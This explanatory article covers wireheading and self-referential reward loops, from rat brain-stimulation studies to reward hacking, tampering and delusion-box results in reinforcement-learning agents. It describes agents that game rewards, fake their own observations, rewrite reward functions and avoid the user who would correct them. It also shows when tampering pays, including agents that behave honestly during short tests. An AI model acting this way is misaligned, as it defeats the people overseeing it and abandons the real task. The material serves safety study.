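# Wireheading and self-referential reward loops: why a fixed-goal agent might stay in its own cycle, and how the cycle could be detected

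## What are wireheading and self-referential reward loops?

Wireheading is the direct stimulation of an agent's own reward mechanism instead of achieving what the mechanism is meant to reward. The word comes from science fiction about people with wires in their brains, and the idea dates back to experiments on rats in the 1950s. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now apply the word to machines. An AI system wireheads when it takes control of the number that measures its success and neglects the task the number is meant to measure. Wireheading is one kind of self-referential reward loop, in which an agent's own signal, memory or earlier success satisfies its objective, so the agent keeps returning to the same point.

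### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In 1953, the psychologist James Olds was learning brain surgery at McGill University from Peter Milner, a graduate student. They wanted to put electrodes into the midbrains of rats, but Olds placed his first one much too far forward, as Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*. Olds switched on the current whenever this rat visited one corner, and the rat kept going back there. In his 1956 account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds reported that a few well-timed shocks then drew the rat to a different corner within five minutes. The rat died before the tests were over, and nobody could examine its brain. An X-ray suggested that the electrode's tip was in or near the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, according to Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*.

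To measure the effect, Milner built a Skinner box, a small enclosure with a lever that an animal can press for a reward, in this case a brief pulse of current into the rat's brain. The results appeared in Olds and Milner (1954), *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, and NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* sets out the procedure. Over two days, each rat spent three hours with a lever that delivered current and half an hour with the current off, and the experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which it pressed at least once. They took the electrode's site to be rewarding if the rat pressed more with the current on, and punishing if it pressed less. At many sites the current made no difference.

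The first rat given a lever that sent current into its brain pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after thirty minutes, the rat tried the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. A single shock from the experimenter started it pressing again. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that, with no current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, later rates ranged from about 200 an hour at some sites in the front of the brain to about 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus and 7,000 at one midbrain site.

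Olds used mazes to test whether this behavior was more than a twitch in a cramped box. Rats learned a maze for brain stimulation almost as fast as other rats learned it for food, and they ran it quickly on the first trial of the morning, a day after their last stimulation. Rats seeking stimulation also crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and they endured more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

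Popular versions of the story overstate its best-known part, the starvation. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, says some of the rats pressed the button until they died of hunger or thirst, but the 1954 sessions were much too short for that. Early on, Olds did see a hungry rat ignore food for stimulation. The rat had gone a day without eating and was on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. It received stimulation halfway along the right arm, always stopped there, and never went on to the food. Olds's later essay, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, describes a harsher test in which rats had 45 minutes a day to press a pedal for food, just enough to stay healthy. When the box also offered brain stimulation, they gave up food almost entirely, and Olds judged that they would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in.

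Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, found that the effect of self-stimulation varied with electrode position. Of ten rats with electrodes aimed at the hypothalamus, six spent most of each session stimulating themselves and "self-starved". The other four kept their weight, as did every rat with a septal electrode. The summary contrasts the six with "surviving" animals, so some of them may well have died. The popular story is therefore partly true, but it holds for certain electrode positions and for rats that had to eat and press for stimulation in the same short session.

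Not every rat pressed without limit. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. But a rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, and only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours, which Olds interpreted as real satiation.

People have used similar devices. In 1972, the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a patient, known as B-19, who reported pleasure and warmth and protested each time the experimenters took the device away. A 1986 case report describes a woman with a stimulator at home who spent entire days using it, neglected her family, and got an open sore on her finger from adjusting the current.

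Unlike B-19, a rat cannot report pleasure, so its pressing measures only how hard it will work. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls believing until the late 1980s that wanting a reward and liking it were inseparable. Studies of food reward in rats then showed that one can occur without the other. In AI, "reward" means only something that steers behaviour and does not imply any feeling.

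### How the word reached AI

Larry Niven's story "The Organleggers" appeared in *Galaxy* in January 1969 and was later retitled "Death by Ecstasy" (SF Encyclopedia, *Organlegging*). In the story, a detective finds an old friend dead in an armchair, starved and grinning, with an implant called a droud that had fed current to the pleasure centres of his brain (plot summary in SFF Remembrance, *Novella Review*, 2025).

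Many writers credit this story with the word "wirehead", though the review mentions only "current" addicts. A poster on the Straight Dope message board, in *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, dates Niven's first use of the word to *The Ringworld Engineers* in 1980 and claims it appeared earlier in William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959). This is weak evidence, and the first use remains uncertain. Programmers also used the word in another sense. The hacker-slang entry *wirehead* defines it as a hardware or network expert and suggests that it came from the science-fiction term for a brain-stimulation addict.

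In writing about AI, wireheading still resembles addiction but doesn't require a brain. AISafety.info describes an agent with an internal counter that registers how satisfied it is. Wireheading is then anything that directly raises the counter while the agent's goals in the world remain unmet.

### The basic terms, with one robot

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on its goal and what it observes. For example, a robot that vacuums a four-room flat might check its camera once a minute and choose whether to drive, vacuum, empty the dustbin or return to the charger.

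A reward is a number the agent receives at each step, meant to show how well it is doing. The reward function is the rule or program that calculates that number from the situation. In this robot, a program compares the latest camera pictures and gives 1 point when a room has gone from dirty to clean, and 0 otherwise.

The robot does not simply grab the next point. It tries to maximise its return, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones counted for less:

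$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point ten minutes from now counts for about 0.35 now, and one fifty minutes away for about 0.005. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fifty-minute point still counts for about 0.6, so the same robot gives far more weight to later rewards. The formula includes only rewards, so two afternoons with the same sequence of rewards have the same return, even if one ends with a spotless flat and the other with a filthy one.

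A utility function scores outcomes or whole histories directly, whether or not anything sends a reward signal. For example, it might give 10 points if all four rooms are clean at six o'clock, where "clean" describes the floors themselves and not any sensor reading. A robot with this objective aims for clean floors rather than a reward signal, but it still has to judge the floors through its camera.

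A goal state is a state that the objective scores as success, here four clean rooms. A fixed goal is an objective that the agent's own reasoning and learning do not change. The robot may discover better routes, or work out that its designers would prefer it to leave the cat alone, but its objective stays the same. It can therefore learn what people meant by the goal and still not pursue that.

### Reward hacking, reward tampering, wireheading

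Reward hacking, the broadest of these terms, means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. If the robot sweeps the dust under the sofa, where the camera cannot see it, the robot still gets the point, and the camera and the program both work as built.

Reward tampering is reward hacking by changing the process that computes or delivers the reward. A cleaning robot might edit its scoring program so that a room with a few crumbs left counts as clean. It would still vacuum, but less thoroughly. In wireheading, the robot takes direct control of the reward signal. It repeatedly writes a 1 into the memory cell that holds its reward, so cleaning no longer affects its score. Some cases are harder to classify, such as putting a cloth over the robot's camera. This is tampering if the camera is part of the reward process, and ordinary reward hacking if the camera is just another object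 in the flat.

Usage varies. AISafety.info treats reward tampering as an overlapping term for an agent's interference with its reward. It also applies "wirehead" to an AI that makes people happy by crude means such as heroin, which acts on the human reward mechanism. The glossary of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, allows a broader sense that covers any method of producing "counterfeit utility", a good feeling without the things we value. Elsewhere, "wireheading" and "reward hacking" are near synonyms. These differences matter when someone cites evidence, because a robot that hides dust under a sofa has found a gap in its reward function but may have no tendency to look for the memory cell that stores its reward.

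### Three ways to go round

The robot can repeat a rewarded act. After finishing the kitchen, it tips its dustbin out on the floor, vacuums up the mess, collects a point, and tips the bin out again. Each point is correct, because the room went from dirty to clean and the program scored that change as written. The robot is in a reward cycle, a sequence of states that ends where it began and gives a positive reward on every round. Whether the cycle yields a higher return than finishing the flat depends on the rewards, the length of a round and the discount factor.

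The robot can falsify the signal. Suppose it alternately feeds the scoring program stored pictures of a dirty kitchen and a clean one while dust gathers on the floor. The rule about clean rooms hasn't changed, but the score no longer depends on the state of the rooms. Similarly, if the program gave a point whenever the robot's log reported a finished room, the robot could earn points all day by rereading one old entry, which might even have been true when the robot wrote it.

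The robot can also rewrite its goal, replacing "a room has gone from dirty to clean" with "the robot is on its charger", and then sit on its charger. Every reading is then accurate, but the robot satisfies the new rule instead of the original one.

Whether an agent with a fixed goal can have a reason to edit its own scoring program depends on what the goal is. If the robot's objective is to maximise the scoring program's output, editing the program is one more way to pursue that same objective. If the objective is clean floors, the edit would defeat it, and a robot that foresaw this would have a reason to avoid it, though it could still edit the program by accident.

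Olds's rats are closest to the falsified-signal case. Olds thought the electric current excited cells that normally carry the effects of food and sex, so the rats got that excitation without either. But the experimenters installed this shortcut and gave the rats a pedal to trigger it, whereas a robot would have to find or build its own.

### Whether it can tell, and whether it would stop

An agent may be clever enough to notice that it is in a loop and still have no reason to stop.

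A cleaning robot that keeps emptying its dustbin so it can clean up the same dirt can detect that it is repeating itself. Its log may list 400 spills in the same kitchen, and its planner may predict the next one to the second. But it has no reason to stop, because each round earns reward under its objective and repetition doesn't reduce the return. A more intelligent robot would probably just complete each round faster. The maze experiments showed something similar, as rats learned to get back to the electrical brain stimulation sooner. Patient B-19 could talk about his brain-stimulation unit, and he still wanted it back when it was taken away.

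Suppose a robot's objective is clean floors, but its camera has frozen on yesterday's picture of a spotless flat. The robot stays on its charger because it can't see that the floors are now dirty. Greater intelligence might help it discover the error, but only if it receives evidence that contradicts the picture, such as grit in its wheels or a complaint from the owner.

Before the robot rewrote its goal, it had a reason not to do so if it cared about floors. Afterwards, it may remember exactly what it did, but its new goal gives it no reason to undo the change.

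## When does going round in circles pay better than finishing the task?

The robot that keeps emptying its dustbin to vacuum up the mess is in a reward cycle, without any tampering or change to its goal. It keeps going if the loop earns more reward than finishing the job.

### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. One path finishes the task in four steps and gives 10 points, with no reward after that. The other path is a loop that returns to the junction in four steps and gives 1 point at the end of each round. The agent can repeat the loop forever.

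Finishing at once is worth $10\gamma^4$. The loop is worth the sum of a geometric series:

$$V_{\text{loop}} = \gamma^4 + \gamma^8 + \gamma^{12} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^4}$$

With γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 24.4 and finishing about 9.6, so the agent circles. With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth about 1.9 and finishing about 6.6, so the agent finishes. To find where the preference flips, set the two values equal and divide both sides by $\gamma^4$:

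$$\frac{\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^4} = 10\gamma^4 \;\Rightarrow\; 1-\gamma^4 = \tfrac{1}{10} \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma = 0.9^{1/4} \approx 0.974$$

We get the same number by asking whether the agent should go round just once before finishing. One round earns 1 point and delays the 10 points by four steps, which lowers their discounted value by $10(1-\gamma^4)$. At γ = 0.99 that loss is only about 0.4 points, so the agent does better by going round first. Afterwards it is back at the same junction, where the same calculation applies, so it keeps postponing the finish without ever deciding against it.

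With a deadline of 52 steps, however, the agent with γ = 0.99 does best by going round twelve times and using the last four steps to finish the task. Someone who checked only the result would see a completed task and miss the cycling.

A bigger prize for finishing also helps, but the prize needed grows with the discount factor γ. To beat this loop, it must exceed $1/(1-\gamma^4)$, which is about 25 points at γ = 0.99 and about 250 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting or a deadline, no finite prize is enough. Designers usually want a high discount factor because an agent that ignores distant rewards can't carry out long tasks, but a high discount factor also makes small repeatable rewards more attractive.

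### The bicycle, the cleaning robot and the boat

In a well-known real case, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from trial and error which actions bring reward. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the half of each lap that brought it nearer the goal and rode back without penalty. Randløv and Alstrøm also noted that circles of a certain radius are very stable on a bicycle, so the loop suited the balancing task too.

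Klassen reduces the problem to a handful of states. The bicycle loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward therefore earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back again gains 1 point. The example has no discounting, so enough repetition beats the 100 points at the goal. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes a football robot that earns a bonus for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly without ever trying to score.

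The cleaning robot that makes its own messes is a thought experiment. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) propose scoring a vacuuming agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warn in a footnote that some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition of the chapter, the agent dumps the dirt it has already collected back on the floor. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a similar robot in an office, which might create messes so that it can clean them up. They add that once an agent finds an easy way to get high reward, "it won't be inclined to stop".

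OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes a real example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it, although most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect racing ability, so it had included the game in an internal benchmark.

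The agent found an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle there, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never had to finish the course. Its score, the only measure it had, was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way.

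These are old examples from simple systems, and none of them requires a clever agent. The bicycle learner could have ridden its first circle by accident, and after that it only had to learn that circling earned reward.

### Bonuses that cancel round a loop

The bicycle's bonus is a form of reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise be rewarded only at the end of its task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which rewards a designer can add safely and traces some well-known shaping "bugs" to other kinds of bonuses.

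Their method starts with a potential, Φ, a number that the designer assigns to each state. It might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of its ordinary reward. The theorem concerns policies, which are rules that pick an action in each state. It states that the policies with the highest expected return after the designer adds this bonus are exactly those that had the highest expected return before.

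Ng and his co-authors also proved a limited converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other form of bonus may change the best policy, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this doesn't make every other bonus unsafe, since some are safe in environments with the right structure.

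Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is the change in potential. On a closed loop, each state's potential is added once when the agent arrives and subtracted once when it leaves, so the bonuses add up to zero. In Klassen's example, a step back now loses the 3 bonus points as well as the usual 1. A step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 4, so the pair loses 2, the same as before the designer added any bonus.

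With discounting, the cancellation is no longer exact. Over a path of $T$ steps, all the potentials in the middle still cancel, but the two at the ends remain:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

A loop of $L$ steps starts and ends in the same state, so the bonuses from one round add up to $(\gamma^L-1)\Phi(s_0)$, which is positive if the starting state's potential is negative. If the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, with γ = 0.99, a six-step loop from the start gives a bonus of about 0.06 per round, which looks like the bicycle problem again.

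But it isn't, because going straight to the goal earns the same bonus in total. If the agent circles for ever, its discounted bonuses add up to

$$(\gamma^L-1)\Phi(s_0)\,(1+\gamma^L+\gamma^{2L}+\dots) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

which is 1 point here. If it walks to the goal, the sum is also $-\Phi(s_0)$, because the potential at the goal is 0. As Bahrpeyma puts it, single steps in a loop may carry positive bonuses, but no policy can raise its return by looping. The whole scheme takes the same constant off the value of every policy, so it can't change their order. In tasks that end, this requires a potential of zero wherever the task can end, because any other value would leave over a term that depends on when the agent finishes.

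Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of bonus in small grid worlds. Their agent could see only a few squares around itself and had to pass through a gap in a wall, or in a line of lava, to reach a goal within 324 steps. In one version, it received a bonus for moving nearer the goal and no penalty for moving away. Shuttling between two neighbouring squares could earn a discounted total of about 2 points, while reaching the goal gave at most 1. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, and the trained agents looped in almost every test. When the bonus used the same distances in potential-based form, 17 of 20 runs learned the task.

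But the theorem describes the best policy, which a learning agent may never find. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave the agent a narrower view and a potential based on walking distance, 3 of 10 runs on the wall task got stuck in loops and never learned, although every run without a bonus succeeded. They suspected the small positive bonus that this potential gives even for standing still, so they shifted the potential to penalize standing still. Even then, 2 of 10 runs failed, and the cause is still unknown.

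Their agents also looped without a bonus. On the lava task, agents with only the task's own reward ran out of time in 38 percent of tests when they always took the action they rated highest, and they were looping in all of those tests. Looping earned them no reward; they mostly had not learned to find the gap. Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence of a reward cycle, including in a language-model agent.

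### When the original reward contains the cycle

Potential-based shaping guarantees that the bonus adds no new reason to loop, but it doesn't remove an existing one. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that shaping leaves the expected total reward along a loop unchanged. Without discounting, a round that earned 1 point before shaping still earns 1 point afterwards.

Adding a potential doesn't make finishing the better choice under discounting either. For the agent at the junction with γ = 0.99, a potential of 5 at the junction and 0 at the finish lowers the value of the loop from 24.4 to 19.4 and the value of finishing from 9.6 to 4.6. The gap stays at 14.8, and no other choice of potential will narrow it. This follows from the theorem, because shaping preserves the best policy of the original problem, which here was to circle.

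Accounts of the CoastRunners boat disagree on whether its points for hitting targets were added to another reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. On that reading, there was a separate reward for winning the race, and a better-designed bonus would have left the best policy unchanged. OpenAI, which trained the agent, describes the points as the game's own score, with no direct reward for progress.

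OpenAI's account is first-hand. If it is right, the theorem could not have helped, because the rewards in the lagoon were part of the original score and potential-based shaping would have preserved the incentive to keep collecting them. Someone would have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing the race.

### Reaching a state once, keeping it, or reaching it again and again

A designer can turn "clean the room" into points in at least three ways. The robot might earn a point the first time the room becomes clean, a point for every step during which the room is clean, or a point every time the room goes from dirty to clean. All three reward a robot for cleaning a dirty room, so an early test may not show the difference, but they reward different behavior once the room is clean.

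Suppose the robot has just cleaned the room and γ is 0.99. It can leave the room alone, or it can dirty and re-clean it in a four-step cycle in which the room is clean for one step out of four. Counting from the moment of success, the two plans are worth:

| Goal | What earns a point | Leave it clean | Undo and redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach it once | the first arrival only | 1 | 1 |
| Keep it | every step in the goal state | 100 | 25.4 |
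| Reach it as often as possible | every arrival | 1 | 25.4 |

Only the third goal gives the robot a reason to undo its work. The dustbin robot has this goal, and it's easy to write by accident. A program that compares the latest two pictures of a room can't distinguish the first cleaning from the four-hundredth. To reward only the first, the program needs a record that it has already given the reward, or the task has to end after that cleaning.

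One-time rewards also have limits. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, notes that a one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate but can still change which route an agent prefers. Once the robot has earned its single point, the goal gives it no reason to protect the result. The two plans in the first row tie, so even a slight reward for something else could lead the robot to make a mess. A small penalty for each movement would be enough to keep it still.

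A goal of keeping the room clean does protect the result, because the agent loses a point for every step the room is dirty. The later edition of Russell and Norvig's chapter recommends this kind of measure, with one point for each clean square at each time step. An agent with this goal may still move in circles. The chapter's simple vacuum agent keeps moving between two clean squares after it has finished, because there is no penalty for moving. But it doesn't spill anything, and a penalty for movement would give it a reason to stop.

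Rewarding an agent at every step for being in a certain state can backfire when that state is only an intermediate stage towards the goal. If an agent earns a point for each second it keeps a bicycle upright, and stops earning when it reaches the goal, it has an incentive to delay getting there. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* makes the general point that repeated per-step bonuses can favour delaying the end of a task.

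There is also a way to repair the dustbin robot's reward without abandoning payment for changes. Let it earn a point whenever a room becomes clean and lose a point whenever a room becomes dirty. If $C_t$ is the number of clean rooms at step $t$, its return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(C_{t+1}-C_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C_{t+1} - C_0$$

The right-hand side is a scaled count of clean rooms over time, minus a constant that the robot can't affect. With a penalty for undoing its work, the robot is rewarded for keeping rooms clean instead of cleaning them as often as possible, so it now loses points if it empties the dustbin on the floor.

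Russell and Norvig concede in a footnote that measuring how clean a floor is takes more work than weighing the dirt an agent has picked up. A robot rewarded for a clean floor needs something, usually a camera, to inspect the floor at every step. It no longer gains by spilling dirt, but if its points depend on what the camera shows, it could gain by interfering with the camera.

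## How can an agent take control of its own reward?

When the cleaning robot cleans a floor, a camera records the result, a program scores it, and a memory cell stores the score that the robot receives as its reward. Many systems also include a person whose feedback occasionally corrects the program. All of these are part of the same world as the robot, so its actions can in principle affect any of them.

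| Link | What it does | How the robot could get a high score there |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Is clean or dirty | Vacuum it, as intended |
| Camera | Turns the room into a picture | Tape a photo of a clean room over the lens |
| Reward function | Turns the picture into a score | Edit the program so that every picture scores 1 |
| Human feedback | Corrects the program | Avoid the owner, or forge a correction |
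| Reward signal | Passes the score to the planner | Write a 1 into the memory cell |

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) sorts reward tampering into two types. Reward function tampering affects the program that computes the reward, its output or the feedback that trains it. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, so a capable agent might use it to set its own score. Input tampering affects the information that the program receives about the world. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination, and then stop driving.

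A robot also changes its camera's picture whenever it turns its head, which isn't tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore ask whether the agent has changed the relationship between its input and the features that matter for the task, such as dirt, beyond what the designers intended. With a photo taped over the lens, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the picture no longer depends on the dirt. The CoastRunners boat didn't alter its input in this way, so its circling was ordinary reward hacking.

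### Rocks, diamonds and a rule the agent can change

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both types with a gridworld, a small map on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds around, and its designers want diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. At each step the agent receives

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

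The designers intend $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$ to be 1 and $\theta_{\text{rock}}$ to be −1, but the program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds by mistake. One square on the map represents the user, and stepping on it sets both numbers to their intended values. Two other squares represent the two numbers. Whenever the agent stands on one of these, that number switches between −1 and 1.

Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. An agent that visits the user and then delivers the diamond earns 1 point a step. An agent that avoids the user and delivers the rocks under the mistaken rule earns 2. An ideal reward-maximising agent avoids the user, switches the diamond number to 1 as well, and delivers all three objects, earning 3 points a step.

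Walking around the user counts as tampering, even though the agent touches nothing, because it prevents the meeting that the designers expected would make the program correct.

In another version of the map, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and the program counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. A special square adds a fake diamond to part of the agent's view, where it stays as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by covering all four visible squares with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

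Everitt and colleagues analyse these cases with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it can affect. In the map with the adjustable rule, two routes lead from the agent's action $A_1$ to its next reward $R_2$:

$$A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

Here $S_2$ is the next state of the map, including where the rocks and diamonds are, and $\Theta_2$ is the rule that scores it. The designers want the agent to earn reward through $S_2$, but it can also earn it through $\Theta_2$. With the fake diamonds, the action affects the reward by an unwanted route: it changes how the picture relates to the world, which changes the picture and then the reward.

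An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a route from the agent's actions to its reward. Without such a route, even a very capable agent has nothing to gain by tampering, and several proposed designs work by removing routes. But an agent may have no incentive to tamper even when a route exists. For instance, if the reward program already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

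The diagrams also show that if the agent and the reward function share a camera, an agent that covers the lens to fake observations loses information it may need for planning. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see where it is going.

As with the cloth over the robot's camera, using the squares that change the rule is tampering only because the designers interpret those squares as part of the reward function. An agent that plans by comparing rewards can treat these squares like any others.

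### When tampering is worth the wait

Tampering often takes preparation that earns nothing. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 points a step for ever, while tampering earns nothing for 20 steps and then 1 point a step for ever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the two plans are worth

$$V_{\text{honest}} = \frac{0.6}{1-0.99} = 60 \qquad\qquad V_{\text{tamper}} = \frac{0.99^{20}}{1-0.99} \approx 81.8$$

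so the agent tampers. It would still do so if the preparation took 50 steps. With γ = 0.9, honest work is worth 6 and tampering only about 1.2, so the agent keeps working. The preference flips where $\gamma^{20} = 0.6$, at γ ≈ 0.975.

A deadline has a similar effect. At γ = 0.99, the agent does better by working honestly if it has 60 steps or fewer left, and by tampering if it has more. It would therefore work honestly throughout a 50-step test, even though it would tamper in a job of more than 60 steps.

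The high discount factor that made a small repeatable reward attractive in the previous section also makes a long preparation without reward worthwhile here. But tampering can gain only the difference between the maximum reward and what the agent would earn from honest work. If honest work earned 0.85 points a step, it would be worth 85, and the agent would have no reason to tamper. If a failed attempt would end all future reward, the agent would need a better than 73 percent chance of success to give up honest work that earns 0.6 points a step.

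Greater ability can favor either cleaning or tampering. A more capable robot may clean better and earn more reward from cleaning, but it may also need less time to tamper and be less likely to fail at it. Cutting the preparation for tampering from 20 steps to 10 raises the value of tampering to about 90.

### AIXI and the delusion box

Researchers often study this problem with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations and rewards. It discards the programs that contradict what it has seen and gives each remaining program of length $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. AIXI predicts the future with this weighted mixture and takes the action with the highest expected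 return. No real computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers can use it to study how an objective would lead an agent to behave if the agent didn't lack intelligence.

In its standard form, AIXI stands outside its environment and can't touch its own inputs. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), removed this protection by adding a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. If the world produces the observation $o^e$, the agent receives

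$$o = d(o^e)$$

where $d$ is a program that the agent writes as part of its action. At the start, $d$ passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four agents modelled on AIXI that pursue different things.

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of each observation, so it programs the box to replace that part with 1, the maximum. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If it believes in the box with probability $p$, using it is worth at least $p$ per step. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without using the box, honest action is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if we generously assume full reward in any world that has no box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

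$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With honest work at 0.6, that is about 71 percent confidence. The box needs to change only the reward, so this agent can still see everything else and may know that the floor is dirty.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal to take over, but it also uses the box. Its utility function gives it 1 point for achieving its goal, which it can do only once, and halves that value for each step of delay. Success depends only on observations, so the agent can program the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If the real task takes ten steps and the fake series takes three, the agent will choose the box even if it thinks the chance that the box works is just under 1 percent.

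Having a utility function instead of a reward signal protects an agent only if the function is about the world rather than the agent's view of it. The robot described earlier would have a reason not to edit its scoring program because its objective is clean floors. Ring and Orseau's agent instead seeks something like "pictures of four clean rooms", and fake pictures satisfy that completely.

The prediction-seeking agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It keeps failing to predict the real world, so it programs the box to output something predictable, such as the same picture forever. Like the goal-seeking agent, it has to replace its real observations, so it can no longer see the world.

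The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It gains nothing from steady use of the box, because it wrote the program that produces the box's output, which reveals nothing new about the outside world. Ring and Orseau conclude that this is the only one of the four agents that behaves as intended, and suggest that it may be the best basis for a general AI. But this agent is meant to gather knowledge, not to do a task such as cleaning a floor.

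A knowledge-seeking agent's resistance also depends on how the designer defines knowledge. Ring and Orseau treat each possible world as a program with fixed outputs, so their argument doesn't cover random events. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, put three knowledge-seeking agents in a gridworld next to a square that produced random observations. Two of them sought observations they considered improbable, and they stopped exploring and watched the noise incessantly. The third valued only observations that changed its beliefs about the world, and it explored normally. The first two got stuck even though they had no reward signal and hadn't tampered with anything.

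### Gridworld tests

AIXIjs, the software that Aslanides built, runs simplified versions of AIXI in a web browser. These agents estimate the value of a plan by sampling possible futures a limited number of steps ahead. In a demonstration of wireheading, the agent searches a maze for a dispenser that gives reward. In Aslanides's usual setup, the agent receives 100 points at a time from the dispenser and loses 1 point per move. A blue square in the maze changes the agent's sensors so that every later reward is about $10^{16}$. The agent looked for the dispenser as usual until the blue square came within its planning range of six steps, and then went straight to the square. After that, every action gave the same reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

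Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extended this test to other links in the chain. They call an agent partially embedded if its actions can affect some of its own internal parts as well as the outside world. In addition to the original blue square, they made three new ones:

- One rewrote the reward function so that every state earned the maximum.
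- One replaced the agent's observations, so that it seemed to be surrounded by gold, the most rewarding thing it could see.
- One rewrote the function that produces observations, so that every location appeared to contain gold.

The simulated agents used all four kinds of square, on maps from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20. Agents that planned far enough ahead wireheaded consistently, but those with less computing power sometimes missed the opportunity. An agent with a short planning range may never consider wireheading, while one with a low discount factor may consider it but judge that the reward comes too late to be worth much.

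Majha and colleagues use their diagrams to predict that an agent gains from faking observations only when its reward function uses those observations. If reward came directly from the true state of the world, the agent would gain nothing by surrounding itself with imaginary gold. They argue that real reward functions always depend on some observation, so this protection isn't available in practice.

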